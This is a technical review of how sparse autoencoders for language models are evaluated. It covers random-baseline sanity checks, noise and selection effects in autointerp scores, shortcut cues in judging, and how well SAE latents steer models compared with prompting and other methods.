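Nobody can build a perfect dictionary for a real language model, but a poor one is easy to make by setting part of it at random and never training that part. If a metric measures what an SAE has learned, the poor dictionary should score clearly lower than a fully trained one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran this check in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and reported that partly random dictionaries scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on autointerp, sparse probing and RAVEL.

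### The three baselines

In the frozen decoder baseline, every decoder direction stays at its random starting value and only the encoder is trained. In the frozen encoder baseline, each latent responds to a random direction in the activation, and training sets only its firing threshold and its decoder direction. In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, the encoder trains freely and the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

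Korznikov and colleagues trained these baselines and ordinary dictionaries on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, with L0 values of 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320. Most of the comparisons use BatchTopK and JumpReLU. They trained every dictionary on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

The best-known numbers are for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma at an L0 of 160, and they come from different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 on autointerp according to the abstract, or 0.88 according to the main text, against 0.90 for the trained dictionary. It also scored 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72 for the trained dictionary, and explained 79% of the variance, against 85%. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for the trained dictionary. The table shows averages over three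 training seeds.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single random baseline matches trained SAEs on all three tests, although Chanin summarises the result as random baselines doing so. The frozen decoder falls 0.17 short on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder falls 0.13 short on sparse probing with five latents. Taking the best baseline for each metric also slightly overstates how well the baselines do, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

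### How much of the match is noise

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with five frozen variants across two architectures and three model layers, which gave 30 significance tests per metric. The trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 tests on explained variance, 21 on sparse probing with one latent and 20 on RAVEL. Each dictionary had only three seeds, so a real difference can easily go undetected.

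The sparse probing gap of 0.029 is close to the standard deviation of 0.026 between the trained dictionary's seeds. The autointerp gap of 0.02 or 0.03 comes from only 200 latents per dictionary. Chanin's threshold of 0.016 was for 1,000 latents, and a smaller sample needs a larger gap to show a difference. These results are compatible with either no difference or a modest advantage for training.

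We can learn little from the RAVEL results for the other two layers, where every dictionary, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that does nothing would score about 0 on changing the target attribute and 1 on preserving the others, so its RAVEL score would be near 0.5. The baselines matched the trained dictionaries at these layers mainly because none of the dictionaries could edit facts well. On layer 12 of Gemma, where editing worked, the trained dictionary scored 0.22 above 0.5 and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it.

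### A frozen decoder leaves the encoder trained

Autointerp and sparse probing don't use the decoder, so a dictionary with a frozen decoder is still trained in the part that affects these two metrics. Its encoder had 500 million tokens from which to learn useful patterns. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to pick a few suitable directions from a very large random list, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

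The random directions also contained some information about the model. Those in the frozen decoder came from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, which favours the parts of the space that the model uses most. When the directions were drawn evenly instead, explained variance fell from 0.570 to 0.430 and the sparse probing score from 0.692 to 0.669.

The frozen encoder is a better test of autointerp and sparse probing, and it did worse on both. On autointerp, guessing scores 0.5 and the trained dictionary averaged 0.90, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. Autointerp scores can therefore be used to tell an untrained encoder from a trained one.

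On sparse probing, the frozen encoder scored 0.638, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing and close to the 0.65 that SAEBench reports for single neurons of the same model. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, and the test selects the best one. The trained dictionary scored 0.721, which is about 0.22 better than guessing but only about 0.08 better than the frozen encoder's random latents.

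### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The strongest evidence that RAVEL can't detect learning is that the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained dictionary on it. This evidence depends on the decoder's directions being close to random. To show that they are, Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 random starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. A soft-frozen latent will therefore almost never match a given feature exactly.

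But a latent can be useful without an exact match. Suppose its random start $r$ is perpendicular to a feature $f$, and training moves it as far towards the feature as the constraint allows:

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f, \qquad d \cdot r = 0.8, \qquad d \cdot f = 0.6$$

The latent's direction $d$ now has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02, so the soft-frozen latent's cosine with the feature can be about 30 times that of a random direction.

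The researchers also tried stricter limits of 0.90 and 0.95. The table shows these results alongside those for the fully frozen and fully trained dictionaries, all with evenly drawn starting directions. The second column gives the result of the calculation above for each limit.

| Minimum cosine with random start | Highest possible cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
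|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues point out that RAVEL and sparse probing scores change little between 0.80 and 0.95. But in the first row, the RAVEL score rose from 0.562 to 0.681 when each direction was allowed to move slightly. This suggests that RAVEL scores do depend on learned directions but stop improving long before the directions are fully learned. RAVEL can therefore be used to rule out a dictionary with random directions, but it may not distinguish a roughly right direction from an exact one.

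The soft-frozen baseline was motivated by how dictionaries ordinarily train. After 5% of its training, one JumpReLU dictionary explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its decoder directions were still near their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions.

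If that were generally true, SAEs trained from different seeds would end up with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs. Soft-frozen latents would rarely match this closely, because two that started in unrelated directions and moved as far as allowed towards the same feature would have a cosine of only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. Most directions in these SAEs must therefore have moved much further than the soft-frozen limit allows.

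The latents that reappeared in nearly every run also had higher autointerp scores, and removing them harmed reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. However, GPT-2 is a small model, and *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between directions from different seeds is still within 1.5% of that expected from random dictionaries. Comparing two seeds is therefore a useful check on a dictionary that reconstructs well after a short training run.

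### Good reconstruction with few true features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

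Three of the four architectures explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. BatchTopK found 297 and JumpReLU found 225, nearly all among the most common features. When every feature was equally common, both explained 67% of the variance and recovered three of the 3,200 features. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many different sets of 20 directions can approximate the same vector, so a dictionary can reconstruct it well without finding the true features.

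TopK recovered features much better than the others, so recovery was possible with this data. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that this advantage carries over to real models, because frozen TopK dictionaries also scored close to trained ones on Gemma. But they have just questioned whether those metrics can detect true features, and if the metrics can't, the close scores aren't evidence that TopK fails to find them.

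The test is also harsh, because its 20 active features share 100 dimensions, whereas SynthSAEBench has about 34 in 768. When the researchers ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, TopK again recovered features best and Matryoshka worst, although Matryoshka had done best in the benchmark's original experiments. The two studies used different training settings and measured recovery differently, so artificial data doesn't yet give a reliable ranking of architectures.

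### SAEs trained on random transformers

One can also randomise the language model and train the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either keeping the trained token embeddings or randomising them too. They also used the models as they were before any training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

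For each SAE, 100 latents were scored by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that autointerp scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

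A random network can still produce readable latents because it preserves information about its input. If an activation is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The feature directions change, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues use toy models to show that this sparse structure can survive a small random network with non-linear steps, and may even become stronger. They leave open whether their results come from the structure being preserved or strengthened.

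The easiest such features are individual tokens. One reply in a forum thread about the paper, titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, argues that single-token latents explain the similar scores, since "fires on this token" is easy to write and test. Data from Heap and colleagues' paper support this. They measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if latents became more abstract, while in random models it stayed low.

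Later work also finds differences that the autointerp score does not capture. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared SAEs for a small trained model, SmolLM2-135M, with SAEs trained in the same way on a random copy of that model. A measure of the dictionaries' geometry separated the two sets of SAEs at all ten layers tested, although the comparison covers only one pair of models.

Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Their experiment changes the model, whereas someone choosing a dictionary holds it fixed. Even then, a high autointerp score may still come from latents that detect single tokens. A user who wants abstract concepts should also check how widely each latent's activations are spread across tokens, especially in later layers.

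### Reading a score as a gain over random

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside a new SAE, with the same data and settings, and comparing them on every metric used to support the new SAE. A candidate's gain on a metric is its score minus the baseline's. Two candidates with the same width, L0 and architecture can share a baseline, and subtracting it can't change their ranking. The comparison with the baseline can still show whether the metric has enough range to be worth using.

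Subtracting the baseline score matters more when dictionaries differ in width, because a wider dictionary is more likely to contain a good latent by chance. Suppose a dictionary with 16,000 latents scores 0.72 on sparse probing and its frozen-encoder baseline scores 0.62, while one with 65,000 latents scores 0.77 and its baseline scores 0.71. The wider dictionary scores higher but gains less over its baseline, 0.06 against 0.10. The gain should get more weight when the goal is to find out what the model has learned. The wider dictionary is still a reasonable choice for someone who only needs a detector, since a latent that matches the concept by chance detects it just as well.

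The baseline should randomise the part that the metric uses, which means a frozen encoder for autointerp and sparse probing, and both a frozen encoder and a frozen decoder for RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder is better for testing how exact the directions need to be. Gains are also noisier than scores, because comparing two gains involves four evaluations instead of two. If they are equally noisy and independent, the smallest reliable difference is about 1.4 times as large for gains as for scores.

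Each dictionary took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one data-centre graphics card, so three baselines add about 36 hours per setting, not counting repeats. That is too much for 126 candidates but manageable for a shortlist of two or three.

Some tests clearly separate trained dictionaries from random ones. Shi and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues in which a frozen decoder did markedly worse at controlling how a model works out which person in a sentence receives an object. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced a trained encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity, in a task that matches equivalent terms across mathematics, code and languages. The criterion, fixed in advance, was that the trained SAE had to be significantly ahead in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. It was ahead in 16 of the 17 eventually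 run, and the random dictionary did worse than the model's unprocessed activations on every row of the main comparison. A user can likewise decide, before scoring any candidates, how large a gain a metric must show before it influences the choice.

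## How selection can raise an explanation score without improving the dictionary

An autointerp score can be a fair measure of one dictionary and still mislead a user who picks the highest-scoring of thirty dictionaries. This is a case of Goodhart's law, often quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary economics in 1975. Keith Hoskin later reworded it and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

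How much harm a flawed explanation score does depends on whether someone uses it to select a dictionary or to train one. A user who selects by the score compares finished dictionaries and keeps the one that scores highest. Ordinary training produced all the candidates, so the winner can benefit only from flaws in the score that already happen to favor one of them. A researcher who trains on the score adjusts the dictionary's weights to raise it, which can produce dictionaries that ordinary training never would.

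*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very simple model to show when selection does harm:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Here $M$ is the measured score, $G$ is the true quality and $\xi$ is the error. If the errors are normally distributed, higher scores still go with higher quality, although the top scores overstate it. If huge errors are common enough, higher scores can go with lower quality among the top scorers. An autointerp score averages 1,000 latents that each score between 0 and 1, which rules out random errors of that kind. Random error therefore does more to inflate the winning dictionary's score than to worsen the choice of dictionary. Systematic error is more dangerous because it favours the same dictionaries every time, so repeating the test doesn't remove it.

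### The luck of the winner

When Chanin scored one dictionary five times, the autointerp scores had a standard deviation of 0.004. Suppose a user scores 30 equally good dictionaries with the same amount of noise. The highest of 30 normally distributed values is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the top dictionary will score about 0.008 higher than the average candidate even though it is no better.

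| Equally good candidates | Winner's expected lead, in standard deviations | Lead on autointerp | Lead on sparse probing, one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| 126 | 2.59 | 0.010 | 0.023 |

A lead of 0.008 is only half the minimum reliable difference between two single autointerp runs. It matters most when a researcher compares the best of 30 new dictionaries with a single run of an older one, because the search then produces half of the gap needed to look convincing.

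If the candidates really do differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of true quality across candidates and $\sigma$ that of the noise. If both are normally distributed, the genuine share of the lead is on average

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.004$ and $\tau = 0.02$, 96% of the lead is genuine. With $\tau = 0.004$, the top of 30 leads by about 0.012, and half of that is genuine. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this form of Goodhart's law seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction.

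The remedy is to score the selected dictionary again on latents and texts that were not used to select it, and to report only the second score. A dictionary with 16,000 latents still has 15,000 available for this after a first sample of 1,000.

### Luck in single latents and in the test settings

Explanation scores are much noisier for single latents than for the average of a dictionary. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 latents at a time from SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open language model. It repeated the scoring with other random draws of example texts, other text collections, another explainer model and reworded explanations.

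For each change, they calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the ratio above with latents in place of dictionaries. It is near 1 if each latent keeps its score and near 0 if the scores are all noise. The first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus. Purity measures whether a latent activates strongly only on its concept.

| Score | New random draw | New text collection | New explainer | Reworded explanation |
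|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| Simulation | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
| Purity | −0.01 / −0.08 | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.48 / 0.29 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

If scores on two draws correlate at 0.18, a latent that scores 0.20 above average on one draw should score only about 0.04 above average on the next. For detection, simulation and purity, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. A user who plans to discard poorly explained latents therefore needs scores from several draws.

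Average scores over a whole dictionary are steadier, but they still depend on the text. The mean detection score on Pythia ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections, a range of 0.033, which is twice the minimum reliable difference that Chanin found for autointerp. A researcher could make a new dictionary look better than one from another paper by trying several collections and reporting the one with the highest score.

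van der Ben and colleagues conclude that scores from one text collection and one draw can't reliably show which of two architectures is better. For detection on Apertus, the text collection accounted for 50% of the variance and the architecture for at most 11%. But these shares describe the scores of single latents. An average over 1,000 latents cancels most of the noise from random draws, and a user can test both dictionaries on the same text. The warning therefore applies most strongly to scores taken from different papers.

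As a stability check, the researchers propose repeating the scoring on several draws and treating the scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or the top latents overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict. None of the four scores in the table reaches a correlation of 0.5 on new draws. Checking whether the explanations stay similar takes less compute but doesn't work, because they stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot. The researchers also ask that papers report the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

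### Explanations that are too broad

Fresh latents can't correct a flaw in the test itself. Gao and colleagues give an example from Bills and colleagues (2023), in which a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "any use of the word stop" gets a high score because it has high recall, but its precision is poor, since most uses of the word don't activate the feature.

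An imprecise explanation loses almost none of its score when the controls are random. In a SAEBench-style test with four activating sequences and ten random ones, the controls will rarely contain "stop", so the broad explanation can score 14 out of 14. If five of the controls used "stop" in other phrases, the same explanation would score 9 out of 14, or 0.64. An explanation that mentions "don't" and "can't" could score 14 out of 14 on both tests.

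Gao and colleagues note that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Overly broad explanations could therefore account for some of the autointerp advantage of wider dictionaries.

Replacing written explanations with short word patterns that can include wildcards makes it possible to measure precision as well as recall. One latent's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so its predictions were nearly always right but missed almost half of the activations. On average, patterns for TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents and slightly lower precision, so TopK did better overall. The method takes little compute, but it captures only very simple patterns.

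The remedy for written explanations is to use harder controls. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) cites a proposal by Ma and colleagues to use non-activating texts that are close in meaning to the activating ones. The controls need to be equally hard for every candidate, or the user will mostly be comparing controls. The purity score also tests precision, but it varies a lot across draws, so it needs many repetitions.

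### Explanations that fit many latents

An explanation can also be accurate without identifying its latent. McCann calls it descriptive collision when several latents share one explanation, and proves that if two latents have the same explanation and fire on exactly the same test texts, any detection-style score must be the same for both. The proof is immediate, and the condition is strict because similar latents rarely fire on exactly the same texts. But the result formalizes the earlier problem of near-duplicate "flowers" latents.

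McCann measured how often latents share a label by reanalysing 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. There were only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents. Identifying one latent among 722 takes 9.5 bits of information, and the label supplied 6.65 bits on average, leaving uncertainty equivalent to a choice among about seven latents.

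The 82.1% comes from data that combine two models and many layers, so it is not a rate for any single dictionary. The "plural nouns" latents come from 18 layers, and latents in different layers can reasonably share a label. Nearly all of the most common labels concern singular and plural words, so the sample covers a narrow range of concepts. The paper's counts also don't add up. It lists 470 latents for one model and 277 for the other, a total of 747, and mentions removing only one duplicate.

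Ten latents labelled "she" and nine labelled "he" are better evidence for collisions within a dictionary, because each group comes from a single layer and component of the network.

McCann argues that a language model under pressure to maximise the score will write generic explanations, and that machine-written labels will collide at least as often as human ones. The paper tests neither claim. The first holds only if someone applies that pressure, for example by generating ten explanations per latent and keeping the highest-scoring one. The pressure is absent if the explainer writes one explanation per latent and nobody selects among them.

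The proposed remedy is discrimination scoring. For each latent $f$, the experimenter finds $k$ neighbours that fire on similar texts. For each neighbour $g$, the experimenter picks texts $t^+$ on which $f$ fires but $g$ doesn't, and texts $t^-$ on which $g$ fires but $f$ doesn't. The judge reads the explanation of $f$ and estimates how likely $f$ is to fire on each text:

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t^{+}) > J(t^{-})\big)$$

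Here $J$ is the judge's estimate. If both latents respond to plural nouns but in different contexts, the explanation "plural nouns" scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the judge reads 64 texts per latent, compared with 14 in SAEBench. That is practical for a shortlist, but McCann has not yet tried the method on real explanations.

McCann also suggests a correction that takes less compute, which is to divide each detection score by the number of latents with the same explanation. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. The corrected score would be a poor target for selection, because changing a few labels to "nouns in the plural" would reduce the penalty without making any explanation more informative.

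### Test items that give the answer away

A judge may be able to answer correctly without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations and scores. In 91.3% of the activating examples, the strongest activation was on the centre token, because the software had cut the excerpt to centre on it. This helps explain why a rule that checks only for a mark on the centre token beat the language-model judges, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating examples) of 0.979 against 0.838.

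The website does not store the marks, so the study rebuilt them from the software's code. If the marks on the non-activating examples had been placed randomly, the rule would have scored 0.880, no longer clearly better than the judges. Another rule, which uses only the number of marks and not their positions, scored 0.969.

The study found a different problem in delphi, a widely used autointerp package. For each latent, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples, so an explanation that describes those particular examples could score too well. Users can prevent this by checking that the explanation and the test use separate texts.

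It is less clear that these cues lead to wrong choices. In the few examples where the cue and the right answer disagreed, the judges showed no sign of following the centre mark. In a preregistered test on 49 latents, the rankings on centred and natural texts had a correlation of 0.73, and the test did not show that the cue reordered the latents. The average score fell from 0.478 on centred texts to 0.331 on natural texts, but the natural texts were also longer and had a different mix of examples. The study did not compare dictionaries. SAEBench is less exposed to these cues because its judge receives the texts without marks.

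A good control is to shuffle the explanations, so that the judge predicts each latent's activity from another latent's explanation. In a simulation test on natural text, both judge models were clearly using the explanations. A commercial model scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and an open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019.

The same control works when choosing a dictionary. If one candidate scores 0.85 and drops to 0.72 with shuffled explanations, while another scores 0.84 and drops to 0.65, the first candidate's small lead is little evidence that its explanations are better. The study also recommends cutting texts at random positions and reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

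### Raising the score through width and L0

A user can raise the average explanation score just by changing width or L0, since autointerp scores on SAEBench tended to rise as width increased and L0 fell. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) also found that TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries tended to have lower detection scores with 128 active latents than with 32.

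Narrower latents can help the reader, but a low L0 can worsen other measures. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 made latents harder to describe with simple word patterns. However, the best single latent detected known concepts more accurately, and removing a latent affected the model's predictions for fewer words. Both of these results worsened at an L0 of 512, which is close to the 768 entries in GPT-2's activation vector.

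*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in language models trained against a learned stand-in for human judgment. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length gives longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a latent may be easy to name because it matches a real concept or because feature splitting has left it with a fragment of one. Selecting for ease of naming favours both kinds of latent.

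Gao and colleagues found that very dense latents can also be easy to explain. In their dictionaries with 2,048 latents and an L0 of 512, the average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, so a prediction that it fires is often right, whatever the latent represents.

Holding width and L0 fixed solves this problem when comparing architectures. To choose the width or L0 itself, the user needs a metric that was not used in the selection, such as absorption or sae-probes. The link between L0 and readability also depends on training. A single SAE trained to work at every sparsity level up to 128 active latents had almost the same detection score at 128 as at 32.

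### Fitting one metric to another

A second metric is a weak check if its designers tuned it to agree with the first. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, set out to measure interpretability without a language-model judge. They used 5,000 pairs of short stories, in which the two stories describe opposite versions of a subject, such as a powerful computer and a useless one. The score combines three quantities:

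$$\text{score} = C + I - \alpha S$$

$C$ is the largest difference in any latent's average activation between the two stories. $I$ is the largest deviation of any latent from its usual activation across all the pairs. The sparsity term $S$ penalises dictionaries with many active latents.

Gulko and colleagues chose the value of $\alpha$ that gave the best agreement with SAEBench's interpretability scores. The rank correlation was 0.554 with no penalty, 0.683 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.708 with $\alpha = 0.25$. They appear to have used the same 48 dictionaries to choose $\alpha$ and to measure the agreement, since their other 45 dictionaries had no SAEBench scores. The correlation would therefore probably be a little lower than 0.708 on new dictionaries. Choosing $\alpha$ on half of the 48 and measuring the agreement on the other half would fix this.

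A bigger concern is that the penalty for active latents could explain the improvement by itself. Autointerp scores tend to fall as L0 rises, so subtracting the penalty would improve the agreement even if the latents' responses to the stories were uninformative. The comparison of formulas omits the natural control, which is to rank the dictionaries by $S$ alone. A user could also raise the CE-Bench score by lowering L0, without changing how the latents respond to the stories.

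CE-Bench may still be useful as a quick filter during development, which is how Gulko and colleagues recommend using it. But it can't provide independent support for a dictionary already chosen by its autointerp score. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test is a better second check because it needs no written explanation and wasn't fitted to autointerp scores.

Another option is to repeat the scoring with another company's language models. This can expose errors specific to one explainer or judge, but it won't help detect explanations that are too broad, because every judge is given the same easy controls.

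### Training against the score

Apparently no one has published an experiment that trains a dictionary directly on an autointerp score and reports the effect on its other metrics, so the danger has been argued for but not measured. One obstacle is that the score depends on written text, so ordinary gradient-based training can't use it without a substitute. Metrics computed directly from activations, such as CE-Bench, would be easier to train against.

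The main reason to expect damage is that strong optimisation can push a dictionary outside the range in which the score is known to work. *Embedded Agency* calls this extremal Goodhart. The evidence that explanation scores agree with human ratings comes from dictionaries with ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether people would still find the latents meaningful after training had changed them to raise a judge's score. Keeping the reconstruction term in the loss would limit how far a dictionary could move, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful latents.

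The closest measured case involves a judge instead of a dictionary. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* trained a small model on Neuronpedia's centred examples to predict which tokens activate a latent. The model scored 0.526 on new latents, but a version trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On natural text, the full model's score fell to 0.193. This suggests that it had learned where activations usually appear in a cropped text. The ready-made judges showed no clear sign of using that cue. However, a preregistered test with blank explanations did not meet its criterion for a shortcut.

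Research on new architectures also optimises against the metrics, but more slowly. Chanin describes a cycle in which each new design relies on small improvements in benchmark scores, and later work builds on whichever design won. After many rounds, this selects more strongly for high scores than one user choosing among 30 dictionaries. Holding one metric back until the end gives some protection, but only once. If the result is disappointing and the user picks another candidate because of it, that metric has become part of the selection too.

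## Whether more interpretable dictionaries steer models better

Steering means adding a latent's direction to a model's activations while it generates text, to push the text towards the latent's concept. Users often choose the latent by its written explanation, but *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 90 dictionaries and found only a weak link between their autointerp scores and how well they steered.

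### How researchers score steering

The usual method changes the activation $x$ at one layer:

$$x^{\text{steer}} = x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

Here $v_f$ is the direction of latent $f$, $m_f$ is a typical scale for it, such as its largest activation on ordinary text, and $\alpha$ is the steering factor. If a baseball latent has a largest activation of 30 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the experimenter adds 15 times its direction. A factor that is too small has no visible effect, and one that is too large makes the model repeat itself.

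The steering score is meant to penalise both failures. A language model acting as judge gives each steered text three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. The concept rating $C$ is for how well the text includes the concept, the instruction rating $I$ is for how well it relates to the user's request, and the fluency rating $F$ is for how natural it reads. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } C, I \text{ or } F \text{ is } 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

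Suppose the request is for weekend plans and the latent is about baseball. A slightly awkward text that suggests going to a game might get ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for a steering score of 1.5. A fluent, helpful text that never mentions baseball gets 0, 2 and 2. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its steering score is 0.

Since the ratings are whole numbers, a text can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average of 0.15 therefore means at least 85% of the texts scored zero.

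### Prompting and other simple baselines

This score comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark *AxBench* compares steering methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter instruction-following versions of Gemma 2. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's explanations of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, they steered the model on ten requests with 14 steering factors, used five of the requests to pick the best factor, and scored the responses to the other five.

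SAE steering averaged 0.165. Prompting the model to include the concept averaged 0.894, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, averaged 0.615. DiffMean, which steers along the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept, also scored higher than the SAE, at 0.239. DiffMean needs labelled texts for every concept, which an SAE does not, but 144 texts per concept were enough for this result.

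Wu and colleagues then used the same labelled texts to pick the SAE latent that best detected each concept. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The steering score was 0.157, slightly lower than before. Choosing latents that detect concepts better may therefore not improve steering.

They also partly blame Neuronpedia's explanations, which tend to describe specific words and miss more abstract concepts. A steering score depends on the explanation as well as the latent. If a latent reliably makes the model write about travel but its explanation is "airports", many of the resulting texts will get a concept rating of 0.

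### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the poor results came largely from steering with the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that respond to patterns in the input from latents that change what the model writes next. To tell them apart, they first project a latent's direction onto the model's vocabulary (the logit lens) and list the 20 tokens it favours most.

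The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the latent strongly, and look at the listed token that now ranks highest:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p \qquad\qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

Here $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ is its rank, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. One latent in a late layer of Gemma 2 promotes the token "hair". It has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produces a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair. An early-layer latent for "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary".

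Few of the 100 latents sampled per layer scored high on both measures. Latents in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on the 9-billion-parameter model and discarded latents with low output scores. The table shows their results below the original ones.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
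|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeat run, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeat run, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
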